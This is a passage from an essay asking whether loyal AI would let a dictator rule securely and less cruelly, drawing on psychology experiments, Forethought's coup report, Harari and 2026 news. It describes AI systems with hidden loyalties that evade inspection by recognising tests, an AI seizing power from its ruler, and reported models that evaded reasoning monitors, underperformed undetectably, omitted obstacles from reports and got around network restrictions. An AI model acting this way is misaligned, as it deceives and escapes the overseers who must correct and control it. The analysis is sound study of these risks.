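| The skilled member's role in a puzzle task | Directing or building | Timing the others with a stopwatch |
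| Whom to leave out of the task | An inept member | The skilled member |
| How many clues to share | All of them | They kept most of the best ones |
| Where the skilled member should work | With the others | Alone in another room |
| Which task to give a gifted student of literature and creative writing | A verbal task | A maths task |

None of this happened when the leader's position was secure or when everyone was equal. Leaders who didn't much want power put the group first even when they could lose their position. Mead and Maner (2012), in *On keeping your enemies close*, found that insecure, power-hungry leaders also kept a skilled subordinate nearby. In one experiment, these leaders placed their seat and the subordinate's about 5 inches apart, compared with about 25 inches in groups of equals. The more they worried about being outperformed, the closer they sat.

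These experiments support the relaxation claim as it applies to instrumental motives. Leaders stopped undermining people once doing so no longer protected their own position, and security made the most difference to those who wanted power most. That matters because people who want power tend to put themselves forward as leaders, as Maner told Kellogg Insight (*Why Bad Bosses Sabotage Their Teams*, 2015).

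But the secure leaders had no reason to waste their best worker, and in one experiment the group won more prizes if it scored well. Nobody had a chance to be cruel for its own sake, so the experiments can't show whether a secure leader would be. Maner and Case use the results to question the saying that absolute power corrupts, but the leaders had far less than absolute power, since they were running a puzzle task under an experimenter's supervision.

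Even insecure leaders stopped suppressing skilled members when their group was competing against another, because they came to see those members as allies. Stalin, by contrast, became more repressive when he faced foreign rivals. A likely reason is that he feared his subordinates would join the enemy, which no student in these experiments could do.

Maner advises companies to let bosses know their jobs are safe for perhaps two or three years, then allow a change of leader if there is good reason for one. He also wants bosses to know they will have to answer for their decisions, whereas loyal AI would make rulers secure without making them accountable.

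It is unclear how reliable these findings are. Most of the experiments come from one group of researchers, and an effect that appears only in some people under some conditions is easy to find by chance. Other laboratories have failed to repeat many social psychology findings from the same period. Georgesen and Harris independently found that insecurity made bosses worse, but their insecure bosses were hardest on employees they thought were bad at the job, while Maner's targeted the good ones. Suppressing a talented rival makes sense as self-protection, but giving less to someone who seems incompetent may come from a worried boss's irritation or simply from a low opinion of the work.

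### Power without competence or respect

A leader whose job is safe can still feel inadequate. *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (Fast and Chen, 2009) reports four studies in which people with power were more aggressive if they also felt incompetent in their role. The pattern appeared whether the researchers measured people's power at work, asked them to recall having power or gave them power in the laboratory. In two of the studies, the researchers first boosted some participants' sense of self-worth, and those participants did not show the extra aggression.

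Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, studied people who had power but little respect. According to Vice's *The danger of a guard clerk or middle manager*, students believed they would do a business exercise with another student, as either a high-status "Idea Producer" or a low-status "Worker". The experimenters separately varied how much power each role carried. The students then chose activities for their partners from a list of ten, some of them demeaning, such as barking like a dog. Those with power and low status chose more of the demeaning activities.

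Making someone bark gains the student nothing obvious and doesn't protect his position, so it is closer to non-instrumental cruelty than anything in Maner's experiments, though much milder than what prisoners suffer. If people with power are cruel partly because they feel despised or inadequate, a loyal army alone would not remove that motive in a ruler.

The finding fits a camp guard better than a head of state, who usually has plenty of status. Vice also linked it to clerks and military prisons. Machines that replaced the guards would presumably have no wounded pride to take out on prisoners, so some everyday humiliation might end even if the ruler's orders stayed the same. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) article on later research by the same three psychologists and Eric Anicich, Halevy took the view that such people behave badly because of their position, not because they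 are unpleasant. Seth Herd likewise believes that circumstances shape conduct more than most of us suppose.

Loyal AI might give a ruler new reasons to feel inadequate. It would be better than he was at every part of his job, and everyone would know that he owed his position to it. He might take credit for the AI's successes and feel competent, or he might resent anyone who pointed out that the AI was really governing. The experiments suggest that he would be less likely to act aggressively towards his subjects if he felt competent.

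### Selfishness and risk among secure leaders

Other experiments found that power itself made people behave worse. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how much money they and their followers would receive. Leaders with more followers, or more freedom in how to divide the money, made more selfish choices.

This is easy to reconcile with Maner's results. His secure leaders gained nothing by hurting the group, whereas these leaders could make money at their followers' expense. Removing the threat helped with Maner's leaders because it was their only reason to do harm. Herd could fairly reply that a ruler with superintelligence won't need anyone's money. But he might also want status or obedience, and more power would give him more opportunities to take them.

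In *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) reviewed the research on how power changes people. They accepted that it does, but thought psychologists didn't yet fully understand how much, or how it affects people's decisions and relationships.

Security can also make leaders take bigger risks. Maner and Case describe a 2007 experiment in which participants played a standard game that measures risk-taking. Leaders who wanted power or admiration became especially cautious when they could lose their rank. When their rank was safe, leaders took relatively large risks, whatever their motives. A ruler who can't be overthrown may likewise be quicker to try an enormous project on his population, since its failure wouldn't remove him. Good advice from an AI would help if he listened, but Mao ignored accurate reports of hunger even when he could still be challenged.

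### From students to rulers

Experimenters can't let participants torture anyone, so they measure how participants handle prize money, seating plans and silly tasks. We don't know that whatever drives these choices also drives rulers to order executions. The leader in an experiment also holds power for only a single session and has no past crimes, no family to protect and no old enemies.

The students also did nothing to get their power. A ruler who used AI to seize a country would have chosen to do it, and probably hurt people in the process. Maner's questionnaire partly answers this objection by identifying the students who most want power, and according to the same review, people who seek rank through intimidation tend to be narcissistic. But even the most domineering student in a psychology class is probably ordinary compared with a dictator. If security calms ordinary people who like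 giving orders, it might also calm a ruthless ruler, or his wish to dominate might be strong enough to persist without any threat.

The students had little reason to doubt an experimenter who told them their position was safe, but a ruler as suspicious as Stalin would have wondered why the experimenter was telling him this.

### Whether safety improves character

Herd expects security to change a ruler's character as well as his behavior. Herd thinks happy people almost never abuse those in their power, that hardly anyone could hold a grudge for centuries, and that people grow when they hear criticism while safe and have honest advisers. The ruler he imagines would hear such criticism, including being called a tyrant, a child and a buffoon.

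Herd says that psychology supports his view indirectly. Nobody followed the leaders in Maner's experiments for years to see whether security made them kinder. The secure leaders behaved better from the start, which looks like a response to their situation, not a change in character. They would presumably have behaved worse if the experimenter had later told them that their rank was at risk.

Herd's comparison with parents and pet owners is stronger, because they have great power over children and pets that can't fight back, and most treat them well. But people usually love their own children and choose their own pets. A ruler would have power over millions of strangers, some of whom he might dislike, and he wouldn't have to worry about neighbours or the courts.

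One of Herd's readers argued that comfort makes people complacent. The reader thought that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant emotions, which people seldom seek out. On this view, many people try to improve themselves only once entertainment and shopping stop distracting them from the feeling that something is wrong, and a superintelligence could provide much better distractions. The reader imagined a three-year-old whose AI grants his every wish and who faces difficulty only when he asks for it. Such a child seems unlikely to become the best version of himself.

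Herd's optimism relies partly on time, since a ruler with centuries ahead of him has many chances to reconsider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of asking his AI to help him become a better person. The chance that he asks at least once is about two thirds over thirty years and about 97 percent over a century. But the reader pointed out that he might first ask for some other change to himself, which could permanently put him on a worse path. If he is three times as likely on any day to ask for such a change, the chance that he asks for moral help first is only one in four, however long he lives.

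Herd replied that he didn't expect anyone's values to change. He said the ruler only needs slightly more goodwill than ill will, and to tell his AI to make people's lives better. This answers the complacency objection, but it gives up much of Herd's original argument. In his essay, he argued that a ruler's values on taking power probably wouldn't determine the long-term result, because decades or centuries of reflection would refine them. If the ruler doesn't change, the result depends on the values he starts with, and making him secure won't give him goodwill he lacks.

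### Esteem and flattery

Another reader objected that a secure ruler might still worry about what others think of him. Herd agreed, but said this was much less stressful for a ruler than expecting enemies to torture his family. He expects a ruler to seek approval by treating people well, though he admitted that horrible behaviour can win status with some crowds.

Herd is probably right that contempt is easier to bear than the fear of torture. But Fast and his colleagues got students to demean a partner just by giving the students a low-status role. Even mild discomfort may lead people to mistreat others when they can do whatever they like to them.

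Maner's experiments offer some support for Herd. Leaders who mainly wanted admiration shared information and promoted skilled members, even at some risk to their own rank. But Maner warned Kellogg Insight against making too much of this, because he had preliminary evidence that such leaders would also undermine the group's goals to keep their standing with subordinates. A ruler like that might conceal a disaster to protect his reputation.

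A ruler would also find it hard to know whether people's admiration was real. Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma concerns loyalty, but frightened people are just as likely to fake respect. An invulnerable ruler could therefore stop worrying about loyalty and still worry that people were laughing at him.

A ruler could ask his AI for compliments instead. Cousin_it fears that a yes-man AI would let a ruler lose touch with reality, so that he saw himself as ever more important and other people as less real. Herd answers that a superintelligence wouldn't flatter by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking. Herd thinks that deliberately deceiving oneself is a weakness, and an unlikely one in the sort of person who seizes power.

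Flattery could come about through many small decisions, though this makes it sound like a single one. A ruler might ask for a gentler tone one week and a shorter list of criticisms the next, each time with a sensible reason.

But flattery might make the ruler less cruel. Fast and Chen found that boosting powerful people's self-worth removed the aggression that came with feeling incompetent, and the Association for Psychological Science's *A Simple ‘Thanks’ Can Tame the Barking Boss* suggests making a harsh boss feel appreciated for this reason. A flattered ruler could be kinder to the people around him while knowing less about everyone else, and that kind of ignorance proved deadly in Mao's famine. The praise also has to be convincing. If Herd is right that the ruler would remember ordering the praise, it may not comfort him for long.

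## Whether a ruler could trust AI enough to feel secure

A ruler who didn't believe his AI's compliments might start to doubt its loyalty too. If he replaced thousands of soldiers and officials with machines, he would no longer need to trust those people, but to feel safe he would have to trust the machines and everyone who could alter them.

### Replacing a ruler's supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, and its report concerns systems that outperform the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking. A leader could staff his army and ministries with such systems and have them obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they would tend to serve someone other than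 the person they appeared to serve. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outwit everyone else.

Forethought doesn't expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default, because many people will want it to follow the law. But in one of its scenarios, an army facing a foreign threat buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when they conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

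Once in power, the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him, and a general strike would achieve little if machines did the work. He might be able to afford the machines. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1. At $1 an hour, running 100,000 robots day and night would cost $876 million a year, compared with almost $16 billion at $18.

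A ruler with loyal AI would have little to fear from the coups and revolts that removed earlier dictators. He might still have other fears, and his treatment of his subjects would depend on what those were. He would gain nothing by jailing farmers if he feared his own machines, but he might jail anyone with relatives abroad if he feared foreign agents.

### Hidden loyalties

Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create a secret loyalty. This would be hard to do unnoticed today because it takes a lot of technical work. But if the company replaced its researchers with obedient AI, its head could order these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then build the same loyalty into the next, eventually including one that designs robots for the army.

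A ruler who tests the robots only once they are finished may therefore be too late to detect a hidden loyalty. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that they serve someone else, and his inspectors would find 80 percent of such loyalties. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to about 1 percent. But if the robots usually recognise a test and behave well, the inspectors might find only 10 percent, and a clean result would leave the chance at about 4.5 percent. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because it would probably miss the same loyalties again.

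A ruler would lose this fear only if he trusted the inspectors, and if they had full access to the systems and their training records and tools at least as good as the developer's methods of concealment. The head of an AI company who became ruler would be better placed than a president who bought the company's product, since he would know about any loyalty he had ordered himself, but he might still miss one that an employee had inserted first.

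A system can also openly put its developer first. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI's published rules for its models remain the only source of top-level instructions. If a president's police used such a model, it would rank the company's rules above his orders.

He might respond by seizing the company and arresting its staff. But the people who built a system are the most likely to find its flaws, so he would have reason to keep them alive and under guard.

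### Copies that fail together

Unlike human guards, copies of the same AI system share the same flaws. If each of 100 guards has a 5 percent chance of being disloyal, and they decide independently, the chance that most of them turn on the ruler is practically zero. If 100 robots run the same software, and there is a 5 percent chance that it serves someone else, there is the same chance that all of them turn on him. Real guards don't decide independently, because each is more willing to rebel if he expects others to join him, but they have to find one another first.

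An enemy could exploit the shared flaws by hacking. Forethought thinks a group with far better hacking AI than anyone else might break into many military systems at once, disabling some and taking over others. The group wouldn't need to control all of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening.

The ruler could divide his forces among several unrelated AI systems, but whether this helps depends on how strong each one is. Suppose he has five, and an enemy has a 2 percent chance each year of taking over any one of them. If one is enough to overthrow him, his yearly risk is almost 10 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single system. If the enemy needs three of the five, the risk is about 1 in 13,000. Forethought similarly recommends that democracies use several suppliers of military AI and that no single person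 direct enough of it to stage a coup. A dictator would have to exempt himself from that second rule, so anyone who successfully impersonated him could command all the systems.

A ruler could stop worrying that someone would steal his AI systems if engineers could prove the systems had no exploitable flaws, or if nobody else had AI good enough to find them. Until then, he has reason to watch everyone with the skill and hardware to attempt a theft. That group would be small, but he might have to monitor the whole population to know who was in it.

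### Capture by the ruler's own AI

An AI could have aims that nobody intended, even if nobody has tampered with it. Forethought considers a ruler who seizes power using AI that only pretends to share his goals. The AI might help his coup succeed and then take power for itself.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators are especially vulnerable to manipulation by AI. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI that learned to manipulate a US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a dictatorship, it might need to manipulate only one person. An excerpt from his book *Nexus*, reposted by Newwz Space, describes an AI taking power by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". Tiberius was a Roman emperor who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander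 of his guard, control much of what he heard.

Rulers have usually kept subordinates in line through fear, which doesn't work on machines. As Philosophy Now's review *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* puts it, "you can't send an AI to the gulag." According to SuperSummary's study guide *Nexus*, Harari thinks totalitarian rulers could become puppets of their own AI systems as they hand over more decisions.

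Harari's argument depends on the AI seeking power. A truly loyal AI wouldn't manipulate its ruler, even if it easily could. But the ruler couldn't judge his AI's loyalty by how well it served him, because a manipulative AI would also be helpful and reassuring. Security chiefs become more important when a ruler feels threatened, so a manipulative AI in that job might invent plots to keep him frightened and gain influence. He would then repress people more, even with a perfectly obedient army and no human enemies left.

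A ruler could protect himself from his AI by keeping human advisers who check what it tells him and can switch it off. But these advisers could also help overthrow him, so he can reduce the danger from the AI only by accepting more danger from people.

To end this fear, researchers would have to find a way to verify an AI's goals, not just its behavior while they are watching. Even that may not be enough. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay in which OpenAI argued that humans might be unable to control a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

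### How reliably AI obeyed in late 2026

Developers' own statements from late 2026 suggest that AI was not yet reliable enough to guard a ruler. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without the user's permission and use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It was also less reliable than before at explaining what it had done, though it had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. A ruler would want soldiers that persist and also stay within limits, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said the two were hard to balance.

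OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

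OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at doing only what it was authorised to do. But Transformer, an AI news publication, quoted OpenAI admitting that it would probably not catch GPT-6 Astra if the model deliberately underperformed.

Most of these are failures in ordinary work, and none shows a model plotting against its owner. But a ruler's life might depend on how his machines behave in a rare crisis, which is hard to test if they can recognise tests. As part of its response, OpenAI named four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will independently evaluate its models and safeguards (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). A dictator who wanted the same reassurance would have to let independent experts study his army closely enough to learn how to turn it against him.

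### The people who keep the system running

An automated army still needs electricity, chips and repairs, and somebody has to be able to stop it if it malfunctions. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got around the company's network restrictions. Monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can halt its research models within 35 seconds of a command, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

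Such a switch is a safety measure for a company, but for a ruler it is also a way for someone to disarm him in half a minute. He has to trust any technicians he allows to use it, and if only he can use it, it won't help while he is asleep or if the AI has deceived him.

A ruler could do without the technicians if AI also ran the power stations, chip factories and repair shops. But then no other human could stop the machines, and his safety would depend entirely on their aims. Until AI did all this, the technicians would be in much the same position as generals are now, because they would be few, hard to replace and able to end his rule. He might pay them generously or threaten their families.

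### Xi Jinping's generals

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has no visible rival, yet he keeps removing the people he relies on to control the army. He chairs the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which also included six officers in 2022. The table shows what had happened to them by November 2026, based on The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

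| Officer | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Party expelled him in October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Under investigation from January 2026, lost his seat in August |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Under investigation from January 2026, lost his seat in August |
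| Zhang Shengmin | Head of the commission's discipline body | Became vice chairman in 2025 and joined the Politburo in October 2026 |

The purge goes well beyond the commission. The party confirmed 33 expulsions at a meeting in late October 2026, and a Washington research centre had already counted more than 100 senior officers who had lost their posts since 2022. Wright (2026) adds in *China's Military Purges Accelerate* that Zhang Shengmin, the commission's one survivor, has led the purge.

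Some of the people purged had been very close to Xi. Fakti's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals* says Zhang Youxia had long been considered one of Xi's closest military allies. Zhong Shaojun, an aide Xi trusted to watch for corruption in the commission, disappeared from public view in autumn 2025 and lost his seat in the legislature the following August.

Analysts disagree about why Xi is purging generals. Dennis Wilder, formerly a senior China analyst at the CIA, told the Washington Post that Xi was removing generals he considered disloyal and then their subordinates, and would probably continue until Zhang Youxia had no influence left in the army. Victor Shih, a political scientist, pointed to bribery, since hundreds of billions of dollars in purchases pass through the commission each year. He thought Zhong had given in to temptation. Both views appear in Infobae's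 *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026), a Spanish version of the Post's report.

Another explanation, which Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave in Newsmax's *Xi's Historic Military Purge Jolts PLA, Reshapes Taiwan Calculus* (2026), is that Xi wants an army that fights better. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’* that the official charges mix disloyalty with corruption, so they don't show which explanation is right.

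If Shih is right, AI would remove much of the problem because machines don't take bribes, although the officials who buy them might still take them. But if Wilder is right that Xi distrusts whole networks of officers because one man promoted them, AI could create a similar distrust. A ruler who found a hidden loyalty in one system would have to suspect every system it had helped to build.

Xi seems less worried about ordinary soldiers. In a February 2026 speech he called the rank and file "trustworthy", according to Reuters' *Chinese President Xi Jinping makes rare public reference to recent military purges* (2026). This suggests he fears insiders, which is the fear loyal AI would relieve most. But we don't know whether any of the generals plotted against him. Either some did and he was never as secure as he looked, or he distrusted people he had chosen himself even though he held all the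 top posts.

Purges also weaken an army, which gives a ruler some reason to stop. In China's army, acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior posts by August 2026, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). If machines did the officers' work, a ruler could purge people without weakening the army.

### Rivals abroad

A ruler can be safe from everyone at home and still fear a foreign state whose AI is as good as his. That state might use its AI to hack his army or persuade his technicians to betray him. This fear would end only if no other state had comparable AI, or if both sides were sure that an attack would fail. Forethought thinks a successful coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually lead to control of the rest of the world. A ruler who gained that control might feel safe, but he might have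 had to fight or threaten everyone else to get it.

A ruler's fear of foreign subversion is the one most likely to affect ordinary people, because a foreign AI could try to recruit anyone with a phone. A ruler who feared a fifth column as Stalin did might cut off his whole country from foreign contact. Loyal AI would help him defend against foreign recruitment, but it would also make the isolation easier to enforce.

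### Death and succession

Every ruler also has to think about his death. If he names an heir, the heir gains by his dying early, and if he doesn't, others may start fighting over the job while he is alive. Loyal AI would need instructions about whom to obey next. A system that obeys whoever holds the office would obey a usurper, while one that obeys a particular man needs a rule for what to do if he becomes senile, and an enemy could try to invoke that rule while he was still well. The ruler's fear about succession would end if he could live indefinitely, or if he trusted the AI to keep his choice of heir secret and install that person after his death.

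The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote *The totalitarian threat* (2008), regards succession as the weak point of totalitarian rule. On Econlib (2005), he asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or had just been unlucky. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat, but life in China became relatively normal when Deng Xiaoping took over after Mao's death. Caplan argued that totalitarian states are at risk as long as free ones exist, because contact with free countries demoralises potential successors.

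In another post, he blamed the Soviet collapse on leaders like Mikhail Gorbachev, who "just weren't evil enough to retain power" (Econlib, 2010). He thought Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and survived. A participant in an Econlib exchange suggested that dictators' successors tend to be milder because a dictator eliminates anyone almost as ruthless as he is, leaving nobody equally brutal when he dies. A family dynasty like North Korea's may avoid this by choosing a brutal heir from within the family.

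Caplan's view of the Soviet collapse is debatable, since the Soviet Union also had severe economic and national problems. If he is right, though, past rulers had good reason not to ease repression, because they might have lost power. Loyal AI would remove this reason. Gorbachev could have freed dissidents and stayed in office if his army had been unable to desert him. But loyal AI could also let a ruler who kept repressing people prevent a reformer like Deng or Gorbachev from ever replacing him.

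AI might let a regime far outlast its founder. Forethought expects that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by having AI preserve and pursue their goals, an outcome often called lock-in. Because computers can copy information exactly, AI able to do everything people do could keep a detailed record of what the ruler wanted and run institutions that carried it out, possibly for millions of years or far longer. It wouldn't grow old, forget his aims or abandon them after exposure to other societies.

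Keeping redundant copies would protect a regime's instructions from errors. Suppose it keeps three copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. If the regime restores any copy that disagrees with the other two, the instructions are at risk only when at least two copies are corrupted at once. If the copies fail independently, the chance of that is about 3 in a million. However, the same procedure would preserve a secret loyalty that was in all three copies from the start.

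Perfect copying also doesn't guarantee that the regime would survive foreign rivals, or that AI would interpret old instructions as the ruler would have wanted after the world changed. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, called his own treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*.

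### The years before a ruler is safe

A ruler might need years to replace people with machines. Meanwhile, he would still depend on officers who could see that he was about to replace them. A general who has a one in five chance of overthrowing him this year, and none once the robots arrive, has a reason to act now. Knowing this, the ruler has a reason to arrest the general first. The ruler may already have AI that can find suspects but not yet have soldiers he can trust, so his fear could be greatest just as repression becomes easier.

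He also has a reason to hurry. If he has a 10 percent chance of losing power each year until the transition is complete, he has a 59 percent chance of staying in power through a five-year transition and an 81 percent chance through a two-year one. But hurrying leaves less time to test the AI, so he would have less reason to trust it. Forethought warns that a crisis could lead armies to deploy AI without adequate safeguards.

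A ruler's repression during the transition may outlast the fear that caused it. If he kills people to survive the transition, he may feel unable to give up control later, like the rulers in Larcom and colleagues' model who fear punishment for past crimes. If he writes standing instructions for his AI while he is still afraid, they may call for the camps and lists of enemies he thinks he needs. The AI could keep enforcing those instructions after the danger has passed, unless he changes them.

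A settled ruler, by contrast, would have good reason to believe that all six fears were over. He would lose most of his instrumental motives for repression, though he might still want to stop anyone from building a rival AI. If each fear had a 90 percent chance of ending, independently of the others, the chance that all six ended would be 53 percent. They probably aren't independent, because an AI whose aims he could verify would help him deal with most of the others. He would also have to decide for himself when the transition was over, probably relying on advice from the AI whose loyalty he was trying to judge.
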